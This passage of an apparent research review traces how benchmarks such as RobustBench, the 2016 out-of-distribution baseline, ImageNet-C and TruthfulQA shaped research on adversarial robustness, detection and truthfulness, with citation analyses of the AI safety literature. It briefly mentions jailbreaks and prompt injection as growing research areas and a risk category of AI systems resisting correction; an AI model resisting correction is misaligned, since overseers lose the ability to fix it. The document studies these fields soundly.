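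According to Gilmer and colleagues, the follow-up posed this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both founding papers and the 2018 critique, so this is close to first-hand testimony, although it came more than three years later. Hendrycks and Woodside later recommended similar reasoning. Researchers could also use image collections they already had.

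In June 2017 Madry and colleagues published the defense that became a common reference point. Croce and colleagues reported that researchers commonly tried new attacks on the models that Madry's group had released. Since 2017 the usual test has used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and has let the attacker change each color value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

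The task was easy to state but hard to score correctly, because nobody can check every permitted change to an image. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper limit on the model's robustness, so a weak attack can make a weak defense look strong. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defenses that later work had shown to be less robust than reported. In early 2020, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) described how Carlini and three colleagues had broken 13 more defenses, which failed in much the same way as the earlier ones.

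Croce and colleagues built RobustBench to fix this. It tests each model with four attacks in sequence, running each attack only on the images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. It excludes types of model that make standard attacks fail without being more robust. The best CIFAR-10 model in the 2021 version classified 92.2% of ordinary images correctly and 66.6% under attack. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the leaderboard meets Hendrycks and Woodside's rule on test set size. Niklas Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

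| Date | Event | Literature at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Attacks on spam filters | Computer security only |
| 2013 | Biggio and colleagues' attack on malware detectors | Computer security, with its own workshops |
| 2014 | Szegedy and colleagues on image classifiers | Almost nothing in the robustness clusters |
| December 2014 | Error rate under small changes (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Slow growth from 2015 |
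| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Slow growth |
| June 2017 | Madry and colleagues' defense | Take-off around this year |
| October 2020 | RobustBench | Well over 1,000 papers |
| 2021 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | More than 3,000 papers |

RobustBench therefore did not start the growth, and neither did the 2021 safety agenda. Each appeared at least three years after the take-off.

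The timing doesn't rule out the 2014 metric, the 2016 agenda or the 2017 defense as a cause of the growth. All three came before or during the take-off, as did the spread of deep learning into products that people might want to attack. The monthly pace rose about sixfold after 2017, which fits with Madry's group having given people something definite to work on, but also with a young topic growing in a booming field. Exact monthly counts for 2016 to 2018 would narrow down the causes a little, but would not single one out, because several plausible ones arrived within about three years.

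*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defense papers cited in review articles on AI security. Both counts were low until about 2015. Attack papers outnumbered defense papers from 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. The paper associates this period with the arrival of benchmark datasets, standard assumptions about attackers, dedicated workshops and more attention at leading conferences. The effect of benchmarks is hard to isolate because these changes came together, and some could as easily be results of the field's growth as causes of it.

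### The reasons authors gave

If safety arguments had drawn in these researchers, some trace of those arguments should appear in their papers' introductions. Biggio and colleagues wrote only about security (spam, malware and network intrusion). Szegedy and colleagues reported a surprising fact about neural networks. Gilmer and colleagues say this observation had "no security motivation attached" and list several follow-up papers that were also not motivated by security.

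Security soon became the usual justification in the machine learning literature too. Gilmer and colleagues cited 70 papers, including Madry's, that treat robustness to restricted changes as making models more secure. They doubted this justification, noting that a vandal who wants to confuse a self-driving car can knock the stop sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. They found that the papers only occasionally mentioned real-world examples and almost never discussed them at length, and they knew of none that used the standard rules to secure a real system.

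That criticism makes introductions weaker evidence of motive than they seem. A researcher who writes that adversarial examples endanger self-driving cars, then spends the rest of the paper raising a CIFAR-10 score, may have cared mostly about the score. Researchers may have described this work as "security" because the label was respectable, and later researchers may have used "safety" the same way.

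By 2019 several leading researchers had set out the common motives side by side. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide whose authors include Goodfellow and Madry, named three:

- to defend against real attackers
- to find out how a system behaves in the worst case
- to measure how far machine learning remains from human abilities

The worst-case motive is the closest to AI safety. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an adversary who searches for it may succeed. But Carlini and colleagues were thinking of unpredictable real-world conditions. Their list of motives does not include long-term risk from AI, although they acknowledged that there were other valid reasons. The introduction to RobustBench does not mention it either, and instead cites uses of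 robust models in areas such as transfer learning and interpretability.

Adversarial examples were not among the five main problems in the 2016 safety agenda, but the 2021 agenda gave them a prominent place under robustness. Toner and Acharya's brief then counted thousands of papers on the topic as safety research. In most cases Toner and Acharya applied the safety label, not the researchers themselves, but Carlini, a security researcher, chose the connection by co-writing the 2021 agenda.

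### Whether the score drew people in

None of this refutes the idea that a scorable task attracts researchers, since it could do so without a safety label. Gilmer and colleagues disliked the standard task but thought it had had that effect. They wrote that the number of papers using the metric "shows how quantifiable 'rules of the game' facilitate follow-up research". This is the strongest testimony for the benchmark claim in this literature because it comes from critics, one of whom had helped to invent the metric.

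There is also good evidence that machine learning researchers began working on adversarial robustness. *When Not to Classify* (2017) called attacks on machine learning a "hot topic" among researchers from both the security and machine learning communities. Gilmer and colleagues remarked on the topic's popularity outside the security community. Carlini wrote in 2020 that people coming from machine learning found it hard to adopt a security mindset, and that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between 50 and 100 papers proposing defenses.

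That makes 150 to 300 submissions in about a year, of which perhaps 30 to 90 were accepted. Most of the accepted papers were probably among the robustness papers that were not counted as safety papers in the conference count.

The mix of papers on adversarial examples supports the benchmark explanation less well. A robustness leaderboard mainly ranks defenses, and most of the papers don't seem to propose any. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can break published defenses, began with just over 10,000 arXiv papers that a classifier had linked to adversarial examples. A language model then picked out 1,652 of them, about a sixth, that might concern defenses. Attacks are also scored, by the share of inputs on which they succeed, so a shared task could have drawn the researchers who work on them too. But many researchers must have come because they enjoyed breaking things,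 or because breaking a defense is easier than building one that lasts.

Interest also grew in areas where the image benchmarks were not directly useful. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 papers on attacks against models that use tables of data, such as network traffic records. The number of these papers rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, though they were spread across 46 venues. The image research may have inspired them, but none was an attempt to rank higher on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

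Even if the score did draw researchers, it drew them to a narrow version of the problem. Gilmer and colleagues tested Madry's defense for handwritten digits, then the best available, against an attacker who could change the background freely but had to keep the digit readable. The model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at random angles caused an error after a median of six tries. Goodfellow's hope that solutions to the toy problem would generalize had not come true by 2018. Researchers had worked hard on the benchmark, but their work had helped with the wider concern much less than the number of papers suggests.

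### The move to language models

Many of these researchers have since left the image task. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), again including Carlini, report in *Position* that the field has shifted to large language models, where its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. In the image task, the attacker could change the image only within a fixed limit and succeeded if the model mislabelled it. Someone attacking a chatbot can write anything and, in some studies, retrain the model. The attack succeeds if the chatbot gives a "harmful" answer. Researchers often use another language model to judge this, and many of these automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so two groups may be testing different systems under the same name.

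The titles on the Waseda list show how far research has shifted toward language models. Of the roughly 40 papers from August 2026 that the classifier scored at 90% or more, about nine concern language models or models that combine language with images or robot actions. Of the 55 or so that it scored below 50%, about 30 do. The classifier was trained on a list dominated by older work, so it gives newer topics lower scores and probably misses some papers on language models. Work on images continues, with new attacks on face recognition, pedestrian detectors and satellite imagery, but the growth appears to be in jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

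The shift from images to language models is a natural test of the benchmark claim, and the result mostly counts against it. If a clean score were the main attraction, researchers should have stayed with images, where the standard problem remains unsolved and scores can still improve a lot. Rando and colleagues set out an opposing view, in which researchers could have invented similar toy problems for language models, such as attacks with a fixed number of added words, but largely chose to face real-world attackers instead. On that view, researchers followed the technology that mattered, even though it meant accepting worse measurements.

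The test is imperfect because language models attracted researchers from every part of machine learning, and that attraction could outweigh the effect of any benchmark. Researchers also kept creating benchmarks after the field had already drawn many people. The August 2026 papers include new ones for prompt injection in long documents, for agents that operate Android apps and for the safety of office assistants.

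## Out-of-distribution detection and truthfulness as new fields or new names

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, corruption robustness and truthfulness are better tests of the benchmark claim than adversarial robustness, which did not begin with a benchmark by safety researchers. Each has a paper of known date that set a task and a score, with at least one author who cared about AI safety. The Center for AI Safety credits Hendrycks with two of these three contributions, "the main baseline for OOD detection" and ImageNet-C.

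The evidence is fullest for OOD detection. The 2016 baseline seems mainly to have given a new name and a convenient score to a problem that several research communities were already studying, though some later users came from outside those communities. For corruption robustness and truthfulness, the older work is easy to identify, but there is much less evidence about who took up these topics afterwards.

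### The 2016 baseline and its score

A classifier gives each category a raw score $z_k$ and then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* flags an input when the classifier's highest softmax probability is below a chosen threshold. For example, with three categories and raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 94%. With raw scores of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, it is 51%.

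The probability a classifier assigns to its top prediction is misleading if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, that probability averaged 91%. But it was usually even higher for real digits, so comparing probabilities still helped to tell digits from noise.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, if three familiar images score 0.99, 0.94 and 0.60, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.85, 0.51 and 0.40, the familiar image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. The AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, such as 0.7, which here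 would miss the unfamiliar image at 0.85 and wrongly flag the familiar one at 0.60.

Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that estimating when a model is wrong is "of great concern to AI Safety", citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* from the same year. They hoped other researchers would take up their tasks and beat their results. They built the tests from existing datasets in vision, language and speech, and included a second method that beat the baseline on some tasks. These choices match advice that Hendrycks and Woodside wrote six years later.

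Most of the baseline's image tests broke one of the later rules, though, because they started at 90% or higher, the level at which Hendrycks and Woodside expected researchers to lose interest. The text tests left more room for improvement, with an AUROC of 75% for newsgroup posts on unfamiliar subjects and 61% for words from blogs given to a system trained on newspaper text. Yet later research concentrated on images, according to Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*. Low starting scores therefore can't have been the main attraction, and familiar image datasets may have mattered more.

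### One problem, several literatures

Statisticians were defining outliers by 1969, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. At least four closely related terms were already in use when "out-of-distribution detection" was introduced, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares them. The differences between the terms are easiest to see with the classifier of 500 insect species.

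| Field | Typical task |
|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Decide whether a picture is normal, treating all 500 species as one normal group |
| Novelty detection | Notice an insect of a new species, often in order to study it, without having to name the known ones |
| Open-set recognition | Name the 500 known species and reject a 501st |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Usually the same, though the unfamiliar test pictures tend to come from other datasets |
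| Outlier detection | Search a whole collection for the odd pictures, with no separate training set |

Open-set recognition is the field closest to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Yang and colleagues wrote that the two fields "are in fact tackling the same problem" and differ mainly in how they test. An open-set researcher might train a classifier on six of the ten handwritten digits and use the other four as unfamiliar inputs, while an OOD researcher would train on all ten and take unfamiliar images from another source. Open-set researchers also discourage using extra training data because they want a theoretical guarantee about the risk of error, while OOD researchers often train their detectors on unfamiliar examples.

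Open-set researchers had already applied deep learning to the problem. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) names OpenMax as the first deep learning method for open-set recognition. OpenMax appeared at a leading computer vision conference in 2016, some months before the baseline. Without the baseline, some later OOD detection researchers might have done very similar work under the open-set name.

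The fields had little contact, so the same idea could count as new more than once. Some detectors learn what unfamiliar inputs look like by training on unrelated pictures. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* finds this idea under the names "outlier exposure" and "background modeling", and a very similar one in anomaly detection. Each field treated its version as new, so anyone counting papers would count roughly one innovation as three.

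OpenOOD, a shared software library, shows how OOD detection overlaps with anomaly detection and open-set recognition. Yang and colleagues rebuilt 35 methods in it to compare them on equal terms: 22 from OOD detection, four from anomaly detection, three from open-set recognition, and six from work on model uncertainty and data augmentation. Four of its nine benchmarks are for open-set recognition.

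Even specialists do not always agree on which field a method belongs to. The OpenOOD paper and the unified survey classify at least a dozen methods the same way but differ on two. The OpenOOD paper puts both under OOD detection. The survey puts one, which uses the classifier's highest raw score instead of its highest probability, under open-set recognition, and the other, CSI, under novelty detection. Hendrycks and the computer scientist Yixuan Li co-wrote both papers, so the difference can't come from two opposing groups of researchers. A count of papers by field will depend on similar choices.

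OpenOOD also complicates the benchmark explanation. In 2022, six years after the baseline paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the field still had no unified and comprehensive benchmark. Some researchers reported results only on datasets where their methods did well, and groups prepared their images differently. Scores on some tests already exceeded 99%. Researchers had still produced a "plethora" of methods, with a common task, a simple baseline and a standard score but no fixed dataset. If the 2016 paper drew people in, it did so without much of the standardization that Hendrycks and Woodside later recommended.

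The comparison with open-set recognition supports the same conclusion. That field also had datasets and scores, so having a benchmark can't explain why OOD detection overtook it. OOD detection's looser rules are a more likely reason. Many OOD detectors, including the baseline, work on a classifier that someone else has already trained, so a newcomer can test an idea without training one.

### Whether the old terms declined

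If researchers had only renamed their work, papers using the old terms should have become rarer as the new term spread. Checking this properly would require yearly counts for all five terms from one database. Nobody seems to have published them for "out-of-distribution detection", so only partial counts are available.

Anomaly detection, the largest of the old fields, kept growing. *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection* (2021) reviewed 128 studies that used this kind of neural network, and found more of them each year from 2017 to early 2020. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) reports a search of Scopus, a large index of academic papers, for work on detecting anomalies in data such as readings from several machine sensors. The search returned 143 documents from before 2019 and 898 from 2019 to 2024,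 with an increase every year.

These counts rule out a complete change of name, but they are weaker evidence about image classification, where the new term is most common. Someone who monitors pumps has little reason to adopt a term from image recognition. Both reviews also concern neural networks, so part of the growth reflects the spread of deep learning.

Miyai and colleagues made a more direct comparison by counting papers at leading venues up to June 2024 that used vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. Thirteen were about OOD detection: one in 2021, two in 2022, five in 2023 and five in the first half of 2024. None was about open-set recognition.

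| Term | Source | Coverage | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | Miyai and colleagues | Vision-language models, leading venues, to June 2024 | 13 |
| Anomaly detection (visible defects) | Miyai and colleagues | The same | 6 |
| Novelty detection | Miyai and colleagues | The same | 2 |
| Outlier detection | Miyai and colleagues | The same | 1 |
| Open-set recognition | Miyai and colleagues | The same | 0 |
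| Anomaly detection (time series) | *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* | Scopus search, 2019–2024 | 898 |

Open-set recognition disappeared even though researchers were still interested in the problem. Miyai and colleagues found that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection researchers had adopted its way of testing, in which some categories of a single dataset serve as the unfamiliar ones. They had also adopted a set of ImageNet tests originally designed for open-set work. These findings are the best evidence that part of the growth in OOD detection is old work under a new name.

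The count is still small and covers only one part of the field. Several of the people who made it, including Jingkang Yang, had earlier proposed treating all five fields as branches of "generalized OOD detection", and an open-set specialist might have sorted the papers differently. The old name is also still used elsewhere. VisionBib, an online bibliography of computer vision, lists a 2025 paper on radar images with both "Out-of-Distribution" and "Open-Set Recognition" in its title.

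Novelty detection declined for a different reason. Miyai and colleagues say scores on its common image datasets had reached about 99%, which left little to improve. This supports part of Hendrycks and Woodside's argument, since researchers do seem to leave a benchmark once that happens. The OOD tests that started at 95% evidently still left enough room for improvement.

### The same people, the same methods, a new term

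Authors have relabeled their work only if the same people are using the same methods as before under a new term, which may be "out-of-distribution detection", "safety" or both.

Mohammadreza Salehi, Mohammad Hossein Rohban and Mohammad Sabokrou come close to meeting all three conditions. Sabokrou had co-written ALOCC (2018), a novelty detector, and Salehi and Rohban had co-written Multi-KD (2021), an anomaly detector. The three then wrote the unified survey with Hendrycks, Li and another colleague. They put "out-of-distribution detection" in the title and cited safe deployment as a reason the problem matters. But they also kept the older term, listing ALOCC and Multi-KD under novelty detection in their table.

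Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, who wrote *GradPCA* (2025), look more like entrants. Their detector recognizes unfamiliar inputs using earlier work by Mariia Seleznova and Gitta Kutyniok on the theory of how neural networks change during training, and they tested it on standard image benchmarks. Their introduction cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the importance of detection to safety and human oversight. They are close to the recruits Hendrycks hoped for, since they brought a method from elsewhere to a safety problem with ready-made tests. But they may just have wanted an application for their theory, and one paper doesn't show that they will keep working on the problem.

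Kevin Gimpel also came from another subject. He had helped build a collection of tweets with a grammatical label on every word, and the baseline paper reuses it. But he entered the field by co-writing its founding benchmark, so the benchmark can't have drawn him in.

Researchers can also adopt the methods without the new name. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) keeps an older label in its title but uses the 2016 baseline and two of its successors as detectors. A title search for the new term would miss it. Counts of the new term can therefore include old open-set work and omit researchers who adopted the baseline.

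Researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection use the word "safety" more readily than the early adversarial example researchers did. Yang and colleagues open their 2021 survey by saying that detection is critical to reliable and safe machine learning, and their main example is a self-driving car that hands control back to the driver. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use the word in their title, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. ETO is therefore partly following the researchers' own usage when it names OOD detection as one of the notable clusters in AI safety research. But these researchers are mostly worried about accidents with particular machines, which engineers would want to prevent even if there were no field called AI safety.

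### Corruption robustness

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) introduced ImageNet-C in July 2018, though the dataset is usually dated to 2019. The paper also introduced Icons-50, which tests whether classifiers recognize known objects in new styles. The 2019 version replaced Icons-50 with ImageNet-P, which measures how often a classifier's prediction changes as a picture shifts slightly from frame to frame.

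These three datasets would make a good comparison because the same two people made them within about a year and had similar motives. If other groups took up one and ignored the rest, the design of the datasets would explain the difference better than the appeal of safety would.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's modest claim that ImageNet-C "standardizes and expands" its topic is accurate. Speech researchers had shared a dataset of noisy recordings since 2000. In vision, Vasiljevic and colleagues found in 2016 that training a network on one kind of blur did not prepare it for others. Dodge and Karam compared networks with people on noisy and blurred pictures in 2017, and Temel and colleagues had also released corrupted pictures of traffic signs and other objects before ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C was therefore not the first dataset of corrupted images. Its advantages were a wide range of corruptions,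 a single score and the use of pictures that most vision researchers already had.

Research on domain shift, a broader forerunner, studies how models perform on familiar categories in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a classifier trained on photographs has to recognize sketches. Researchers may use a few examples from the new conditions in domain adaptation, but none in domain generalization. ImageNet-C is much closer to domain generalization, because the categories stay the same and Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions. A specialist in domain generalization could start reporting ImageNet-C scores without changing methods or goals, and describing that work as safety would then be relabeling.

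Other researchers did respond quickly. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) took up the same question with a broader benchmark, which its authors thought closer to real applications. They noted that ImageNet-C leaves out rotated, shifted and partly hidden objects. A benchmark can therefore provoke work by people who reject it, and a count of ImageNet-C scores would miss that work.

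One such paper can't show that the whole topic grew faster after 2018. Showing this would require yearly counts that include the older work on blur, noise and domain shift, not only papers that mention ImageNet-C.

### Truthfulness

Lin and colleagues wrote TruthfulQA's questions to provoke "imitative falsehoods", which are false statements a model makes because it has learned its training text well, such as a common superstition. GPT-3 made a different kind of error when it was asked to multiply 1,241 by 123 and answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. It had failed to learn multiplication from its training text, and a larger model might do better.

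Lin and colleagues wrote the questions in two rounds. In the first, they wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. Each of the 817 questions comes with true and false reference answers and a source. An outside checker disagreed with the reference answers on 7 of 100 sampled questions, though Lin and colleagues suspected that the checker was wrong about some of them.

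Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. To check whether odd wording was the cause, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those versions. The drop in truthfulness with size gave mainstream researchers a second reason to be interested, because language models usually improve as they grow. If someone took up truthfulness after reading the paper, it would be hard to say whether the benchmark or the surprising result had attracted them.

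TruthfulQA describes three existing lines of research on false statements. Fact-checking researchers built systems to judge statements written by others. Other researchers tested models on factual questions, usually without giving credit for declining to answer. A third group studied hallucination, in which a model makes up content, and by 2021 Shuster and colleagues had reduced it in conversation by having the model look up documents. TruthfulQA differed from all three by focusing on popular misconceptions and accepting "I don't know" as an answer, but researchers in any of these areas could have used it with little change of direction.

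Reports that only quote a new model's TruthfulQA score don't show that the benchmark drew researchers to work on truthfulness. Papers that propose a method and compare a model's truthfulness with and without it would be better evidence, though their authors may already have been working on the topic. Finding out how many citing papers are of each kind would require citation analysis.

The earliest outside results that Lin and colleagues list come from four projects, and none looks like the work of new recruits. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote TruthfulQA, also co-wrote WebGPT, which answers questions using a web browser, and InstructGPT, which learns from human feedback. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, the first two names on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped write Anthropic's paper on a general language assistant. The fourth project, DeepMind's Gopher, was mainly a study of what happens as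 language models grow. Its many authors included Geoffrey Irving and three others who had written a paper with him on the alignment of language agents that same year.

| Early project with a TruthfulQA score | Main subject | Existing tie to safety research |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Answering questions with a browser | Shares an author with TruthfulQA |
| InstructGPT | Following instructions | Shares an author with TruthfulQA |
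| Anthropic's language assistant | Alignment | Two authors of the 2016 safety agenda |
| Gopher | Effects of scale | Four authors of a paper on alignment |

These results came within months of TruthfulQA's release, when few groups outside the large laboratories could train such models. Academic researchers may well have followed later. But by then chatbots had reached the public and their false answers had become a commercial problem, so many people had reasons to work on truthfulness unrelated to TruthfulQA.

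Growth in hallucination research is therefore poor evidence of recruitment, because that research already had its own name and methods in 2021. A convincing count would include only papers that propose a way to make models more truthful, test it on TruthfulQA, and come from people who had not worked on fact-checking or hallucination before. It would exclude hallucination researchers who relabeled their work by adding TruthfulQA to their existing tests and putting "truthful" in their next title.

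## Who cites safety papers and benchmarks

Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for machine learning researchers, but by 2021 it shared a citation cluster with popular books about the far future of machines. In the map that Toner and Acharya used, the cluster contains 1,268 publications. The other three most-cited publications in it are Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Research on adversarial examples is in separate clusters, which suggests that robustness researchers were not mainly building on the safety agenda.

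Citations can show contact between communities and, if the citing paper reports a score, that it used the dataset, but they can't show why the researchers took up the topic or what they had worked on before. A researcher who has studied blurred photographs for ten years and one who recently switched from speech recognition may cite ImageNet-C in the same way.

### A research agenda among books on the singularity

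The AI-risk cluster includes philosophy of intelligence, studies of public opinion, futurism and a small amount of technical safety research. Its most cited work by far is Kurzweil's 2005 book, which forecast that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* comes second. Toner and Acharya judged 41% of a sample from the cluster relevant, plus or minus ten percentage points. That implies roughly 400 to 650 relevant papers, compared with about 4,200 in their main adversarial example cluster. They left the AI-risk cluster out of their safety total because fewer than half of its publications counted as AI research.

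The 2016 agenda is not in any of the adversarial example clusters, so adversarial example papers probably did not supply most of the citation links to it. The most cited works in those clusters are the founding papers of adversarial example research, one of which already had more than 6,000 citations. This fits the reasons robustness researchers gave for their work, which mostly concerned security or the behavior of neural networks.

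But the map puts each paper in only one cluster, which hides weaker links. A robustness paper that cites 39 other robustness papers and the 2016 agenda would go into a robustness cluster, and the map wouldn't show that its authors had read about AI safety. Even if a tenth of the papers in the main adversarial example cluster cited the agenda, or about 440 papers, the agenda could still be in a different cluster.

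Closely related topics also often end up in separate clusters. The map has nearly 2,000 clusters made up mostly of AI papers, and adversarial examples appear in at least three of them. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a later search by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco, who found 18 clusters with a high concentration of research on trustworthy AI. Separation alone is therefore weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that an agenda full of proposed machine learning experiments was placed in a cluster where most publications were not AI research.

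This may be partly because adversarial examples were not among the agenda's five main problems, so robustness researchers had less reason to cite it than specialists in safe exploration did. The finding may not extend to out-of-distribution detection, which Toner and Acharya did not search for. Both the 2016 detection baseline and GradPCA, a much later detector, cite the agenda. The map also predates August 2021, so it does not include TruthfulQA or the 2021 agenda.

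A better test would measure the yearly share of papers in each robustness cluster that cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Without that measurement, the map supports only the conclusion that the agenda was not central to robustness research before 2021. Many researchers in the field may still have known about it.

### Why the average safety article has more citations

In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, safety articles averaged 28 citations and AI articles averaged 16. This difference doesn't show whether safety research caught on with the rest of the field, because the average counts citations from other safety researchers the same as citations from newcomers. ETO's broad definition of safety also includes explainability, so the safety average rises when hospital researchers cite a popular method for explaining a model's diagnosis.

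A few famous papers can greatly raise an average. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and its neighbors in the AI-risk cluster, for example, are cited far more than the rest. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that, among scientific papers that use AI, 22.2% received 80% of the citations. If citations to safety articles were equally lopsided, the top 22.2% would average about 101 citations each and the rest about 7.

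A small share of famous articles could even account for the whole gap. ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles, so raising their average from 16 citations to 28 takes 540,000 extra citations. If 540 articles, or 1.2% of the total, each had 1,000 extra citations, that would be enough. The typical safety article might then have no more citations than the typical AI article. Comparing the median citations of the two groups would show whether that is true.

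The two groups of articles also differ in who writes them and where they appear. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produce the most safety articles in ETO's data, and researchers tend to cite work from well-known institutions more often, whatever its subject. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) describes a similar advantage for papers funded by large technology companies. Much of the applied work in the wider AI total probably appears in venues that few machine learning researchers follow.

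Age, by contrast, lowers the average citation count of safety articles. Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole, so safety articles are younger on average and have had less time to collect citations. Comparing articles from the same year and conference would correct for both age and venue.

### Maps based on words and coauthors

Three other studies mapped the safety literature. They give some idea of how separate its parts are, but none measures how often other machine learning papers cite it.

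In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research. In November 2023 they searched two large indexes for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citation links from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. From nearly 2,800 candidates, they kept the 383 that stated a clear need for safe AI and offered something useful beyond one narrow application.

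They mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts and found four groups: people and society, safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error under constraints), supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), and adversarial attacks. When they sorted the papers by type of risk, the largest category was noise and outliers. The smallest was undesirable behavior, such as an AI system resisting correction, and it included the papers on existential risk.

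Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is largely a continuation of ordinary engineering safety. Their review is good evidence that many researchers work on safety for reasons other than existential risk, but much weaker evidence that they took it up because of a safety agenda or a benchmark. "Robust" was a common term in statistics long before anyone wrote about AI safety, so some of the papers on noise may continue older research. The review also included only papers that stated a safety motive, so it leaves out researchers who took up a benchmark without mentioning safety, as Hendrycks expected many of his recruits to do.

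Some of the best-known papers in the review are benchmarks. For each of eight types of risk, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh listed two representative papers, chosen by citation count. The two for noise and outliers are the 2016 detection baseline and Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark. One of the two for unsafe exploration is also a benchmark. Researchers clearly found these papers useful, but may already have been working on noise or exploration.

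For *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Their two largest sources were arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. They used a language model to represent each text's title and abstract as 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and a clustering algorithm to sort the texts into five groups.

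One group, on the conceptual foundations of alignment, contained most of the field's seminal work. Kirchner and colleagues found it largely disconnected from the more applied groups, on AI agents and on tools such as language models. Relatively few people wrote the foundational work, most of which appeared on the Alignment Forum. The separation was partly due to which papers Kirchner and colleagues had collected, since adding more from arXiv filled some of the gap between the foundational work and the research on agents.

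To find those extra papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment articles from the articles that alignment articles cite. It performed well, which suggests that the text of alignment research differs from that of the work it cites. But the classifier is less useful for testing whether benchmarks drew mainstream researchers. If a mainstream researcher's paper improved a detection score but never mentioned alignment, the classifier would probably group it with the cited articles. None of the five groups is specifically about robustness or out-of-distribution detection.

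The most recent of the three studies, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examined who writes papers together. From 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as biased decisions. In the resulting network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected through five or fewer coauthor links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

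The division is real, but the 83.1% figure makes it look sharper than it is, because just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network had a mixed record of safety and ethics work. Roytburg and Miller measured the division by coauthorship rather than citations, which they considered a noisy signal of influence. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes their result as a finding about citation patterns, but two groups can read and cite each other's work without writing a paper together.

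Their network provides little evidence about recruitment from mainstream machine learning because it leaves out papers on other subjects. It also leaves out authors with only one paper in the collection, who make up 16,126 of the 20,690 authors. Excluding these authors is reasonable for studying established communities, but it will remove many newcomers.

### Sorting citations by purpose

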